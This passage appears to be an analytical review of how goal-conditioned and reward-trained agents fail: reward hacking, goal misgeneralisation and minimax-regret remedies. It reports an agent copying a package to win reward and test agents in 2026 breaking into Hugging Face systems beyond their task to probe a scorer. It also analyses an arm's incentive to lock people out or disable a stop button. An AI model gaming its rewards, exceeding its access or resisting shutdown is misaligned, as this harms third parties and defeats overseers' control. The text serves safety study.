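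*The Veto Variable* (2026), a preprint, cites a more general result by Joar Skalse and colleagues. Suppose one reward function represents what people want and the agent maximises another. If the two functions rank policies differently and the agent may choose any randomised policy, some change of policy will raise the agent's score while making the real outcome worse, unless one of the functions is constant. For a fixed goal, the arrival reward is a reward function, so the result applies to it too. The result does not show that training will find such a change, and some mismatched pairs are safe if the agent can choose only from a restricted set of policies.

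In a recent example involving a language model, OpenAI describes an agent that was asked to recreate a software package. The agent obtained the original, copied it into its submission and received a high reward. Its written reasoning included a brief question about whether this was allowed. OpenAI reviewed one training run and found that the rewards had reinforced complex cheating of this kind, which had become more common as training went on.

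The best reply in defense of goals is that one test is easier to secure than many separate rewards. A designer can add a second camera, or check that the object moves with the hand, without having to weigh these checks against each other like the terms of a reward function. This is a practical advantage, but it depends on the designer anticipating how the test can fail, which is hard because the agent visits far more states during training than the designer can inspect.

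### The commanded goal and the learned objective

The third premise is clearly true of the input, since a user can replace g at any time. But the agent's behaviour may not change, depending on what the policy learned to respond to.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes the intended objective, the reward used in training, from the behavioural objective, the reward the agent appears to maximise in a new setting. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agent remains competent in the new setting but the two objectives differ. For example, the agent still avoids obstacles but goes to the wrong place.

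In their main experiment, an agent played CoinRun, a video game in which it runs and jumps through a level to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level. The reward function was correct, since the agent earned points only for the coin, but going right and getting the coin had earned the same rewards in every training level. When the researchers put the coin in a random place in 2% of training levels, the agent missed it far less often.

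They found other versions of the same failure:

- **Cheese in a maze.** During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. In tests with the cheese elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner, the agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large.
- **Colour or shape.** The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the gem in 89% of 102 cases.
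- **Keys and chests.** The agent earned rewards only for opening chests, which took one key each. It trained with twice as many chests as keys. When there were twice as many keys as chests, it tended to collect all the keys before opening the last chest.

The colour experiment has no clearly right answer, because the training data never settled whether colour or shape mattered.

An agent's value function doesn't reliably predict what its policy will do either. In CoinRun, the learned values were highest next to the wall at the end of the level. But the policy had learned to move right, and when the researchers made that wall permeable, the agent ran through it and kept going in all 114 cases.

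*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a case of misgeneralization that nobody had designed. An agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order, and during training it could follow another player that knew the order. When the researchers replaced this player with one that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it anyway and did far worse than a random policy, although it could observe its negative rewards. In another experiment, they trained an agent on 25-step attempts, in which monsters were nearly always present and shields were useful. In 200-step tests, the agent kept collecting shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. An agent trained on 100-step attempts didn't have this problem.

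Shah and colleagues say that most of their examples were built to display the failure, so the examples don't show how common it is. Their definition concerns only behaviour and doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally.

### Does stating the goal solve the problem?

The CoinRun agent had no goal input. A goal-conditioned policy with an explicit instruction to get the coin might not have done better, because it could still learn to ignore the instruction. Suppose every training command for the upper shelf comes with a red cup and every command for the lower shelf with a blue one. A policy that uses the goal and a policy that uses only the cup's colour then behave identically during training. If a user later asks for a red cup on the lower shelf, the colour-based policy puts it on the upper one.

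Shah and colleagues observed something similar with written instructions. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten examples of evaluating expressions with two unknown variables, each with questions about the missing values before the answer. The prompt also included an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. When an expression had no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, Gopher still generated a question first, such as what 6 was. The instruction covered this case, but the examples had always included a question.

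In *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, Dorn, Alex and Krueger trained agents in a simple environment where only some goals could be commanded explicitly. The agents generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and the choice between them was often inexplicable. Dorn and colleagues suggest that subtle features of the environment act as unintended goal inputs, as the cup's colour does in the shelf example.

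Goal-conditioned training has an advantage here because it normally varies the goal. If each cup colour comes with each shelf equally often, a policy that relies only on colour fails half the time, and training corrects it. Hindsight relabeling adds variety, since a red cup that lands on the lower shelf by accident becomes an example of that combination. But neither helps with features that stay the same throughout training. Shah and colleagues imagine a scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic to book restaurants for a user's meetings. When she asks for a video call instead, it tries to talk her into going to a restaurant. The case is hypothetical, but it shows how a system could understand a new goal and still pursue the old one.

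Every agent in Langosco and colleagues' experiments learned from a reward function, so misgeneralisation is not a reason to prefer reward functions. But it does limit the third premise, because a user can redirect an agent at run time only as far as training taught the agent to follow the goal input instead of something that usually appeared with it.

A wrong objective can also do more harm in a more capable agent. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a policy that plans with one model of how the world works and another of what earns reward. If the reward model is biased, improving the world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong outcome. Some agents also choose their own intermediate targets, which can also be wrong. For these agents, *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes a separate estimator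 that can reject bad targets before the agent acts on them.

A policy trained with a correct success test can still misgeneralise, and one that follows its goal input perfectly can still exploit a bad test. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both failures can occur in the same system.

### Training on the cases that reveal the difference

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) analyses why ordinary training can fail to eliminate a policy that pursues the wrong objective. Training maximises the average return but stops somewhat short of the best possible average. If the cases that distinguish the wrong objective from the intended one are rare, a policy that pursues the wrong one can still have an average return within that margin.

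Suppose returns range from 0 to 1, and only 1% of training attempts combine a red cup with the lower shelf or a blue cup with the upper one. The policy that uses the goal earns 0.8 on every attempt. The policy that uses colour earns 0 on these combinations and 0.8 on the rest, so its average is only 0.008 lower. If training can stop anywhere within 0.01 of the best average, it may produce either policy. But if half of all requests in real use have these combinations, the colour policy's average is 0.4 lower than the goal policy's.

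The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary. Regret is how far a policy's return falls short of the best possible return in the same situation. In minimax regret training, the adversary chooses the situations where the current policy has the highest regret, and the policy learns to do better in them. For the policy that looks at colour, these are the unfamiliar combinations, where its regret is 0.8. Training that continues until a policy is within 0.01 of the optimum can therefore no longer end with this one.

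Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the best possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return in deployment, as long as every situation in deployment is within the adversary's range. In their grid-world experiments, standard training on randomly generated levels led to goal misgeneralisation. Current regret-based methods were more robust, but they didn't always find a policy the theorem covers.

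Nobody has to know in advance what the wrong objective might be, but the adversary must be able to create situations that reveal it, and the reward must be correct in those situations. A simulator can easily pair a red cup with the lower shelf, but including everything that might change in the world after training is much harder.

### How hard an agent should try

A goal such as "put the cup on the shelf" limits what the agent can gain, because one cup is enough, but it doesn't limit the agent's effort in the same way. An agent that maximises its chance of success has a reason to remove every risk of failure, however small.

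Suppose colleagues sometimes bump into the arm, and it can choose between three plans:

| Plan | Steps | Chance of success | Arrival reward, γ = 0.99 | Arrival reward, γ = 0.999 | Chance of success within 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place the cup | 10 | 95% | 0.859 | 0.941 | 95% |
| Place the cup and check it | 12 | 98% | 0.869 | 0.968 | 98% |
| Lock everyone out, then place and check | 30 | 99.9% | 0.739 | 0.969 | 0% |

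Without a discount, the best plan is to lock everyone out, and it is still narrowly the best at γ = 0.999. At γ = 0.99, the delay outweighs the extra safety. But discounting discourages only precautions that take time. If the arm could lock the door remotely without losing a step, it would do so at any discount factor above zero.

A deadline of 20 steps rules out the third plan, and the agent gains nothing from further effort after the deadline. But it doesn't make the agent try less hard before then. With the remote lock, locking everyone out would again be the best plan.

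With a success threshold of 95%, all three plans are equally good, so the arm has no reason either to lock the door or to leave it unlocked. The designer still needs a rule for breaking ties, such as choosing the plan that changes least. An agent that is unsure whether it has met the threshold may also keep taking precautions. Neither goals nor reward functions can express such a threshold, so the designer would have to use another formalism.

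Under the occupancy reward, the arm also gains from guarding the cup once it is on the shelf. If there is a 1 in 10,000 chance at each step that someone permanently takes the cup away, removing that risk raises the return from 99.0 to 100 at γ = 0.99.

A person with a stop button adds another way for the arm to fail. If there is a 2% chance that someone will press the button before the arm finishes, disabling it could raise the success rate by up to two percentage points. *The Veto Variable* treats human override as a loss that doesn't depend on the goal, and points out that the agent has an incentive to avoid it under whatever objective it actually learned, even if that objective is ordinary. However, an arm that already meets its success threshold would gain nothing from disabling the button.

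### The OpenAI incident of July 2026

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* attributes the incident mainly to an internal research prototype not intended for release. The agents were taking a security test called ExploitGym, where each had the narrow goal of obtaining a piece of data, the flag, by using a specific weakness in a given program. For 198 of the test's 898 tasks, no OpenAI model had produced a correct answer before the incident. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another.

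Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for answers that would let them pass the test. An investigation the following month by the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research suggested a different main motive. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had found a way to work out the flag for any task within hours, but wrongly believed that the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. They seemed to attack mainly to learn how the scorer worked, not to steal answers. About 700 agents took part, although many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside the scope of their tasks. Less common motives included finding solutions to particular tasks and gaining shared access to systems.

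The extra work didn't raise the agents' scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how they had found the flag. The agents spent days on a narrow goal, partly because they doubted they had met it and partly because many of the tasks had no legitimate solution. OpenAI found that as agents spent more effort on reasoning, some turned to riskier strategies.

The commanded goal was to exploit a particular weakness, but much of the models' behaviour better fits the objective of passing the scorer. This doesn't establish what objective the models had learned, and METR's investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to analyse the records, though they describe these agents as often unreliable. The incident also isn't a direct comparison of goals and rewards, because reinforcement learning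 had shaped the models before they received these goals.

One of OpenAI's follow-up tests supports the idea that users can direct agents at run time. Running the models with the public ChatGPT product's system prompt and surrounding software could reduce their tendency to compromise computer systems during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI changed both together, so the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the system prompt.

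OpenAI now plans to reward models for recognising broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent with an impossible task would then have an acceptable way to finish. But the grader must distinguish impossible tasks from difficult ones, or a model could earn the reward by calling every difficult task broken.
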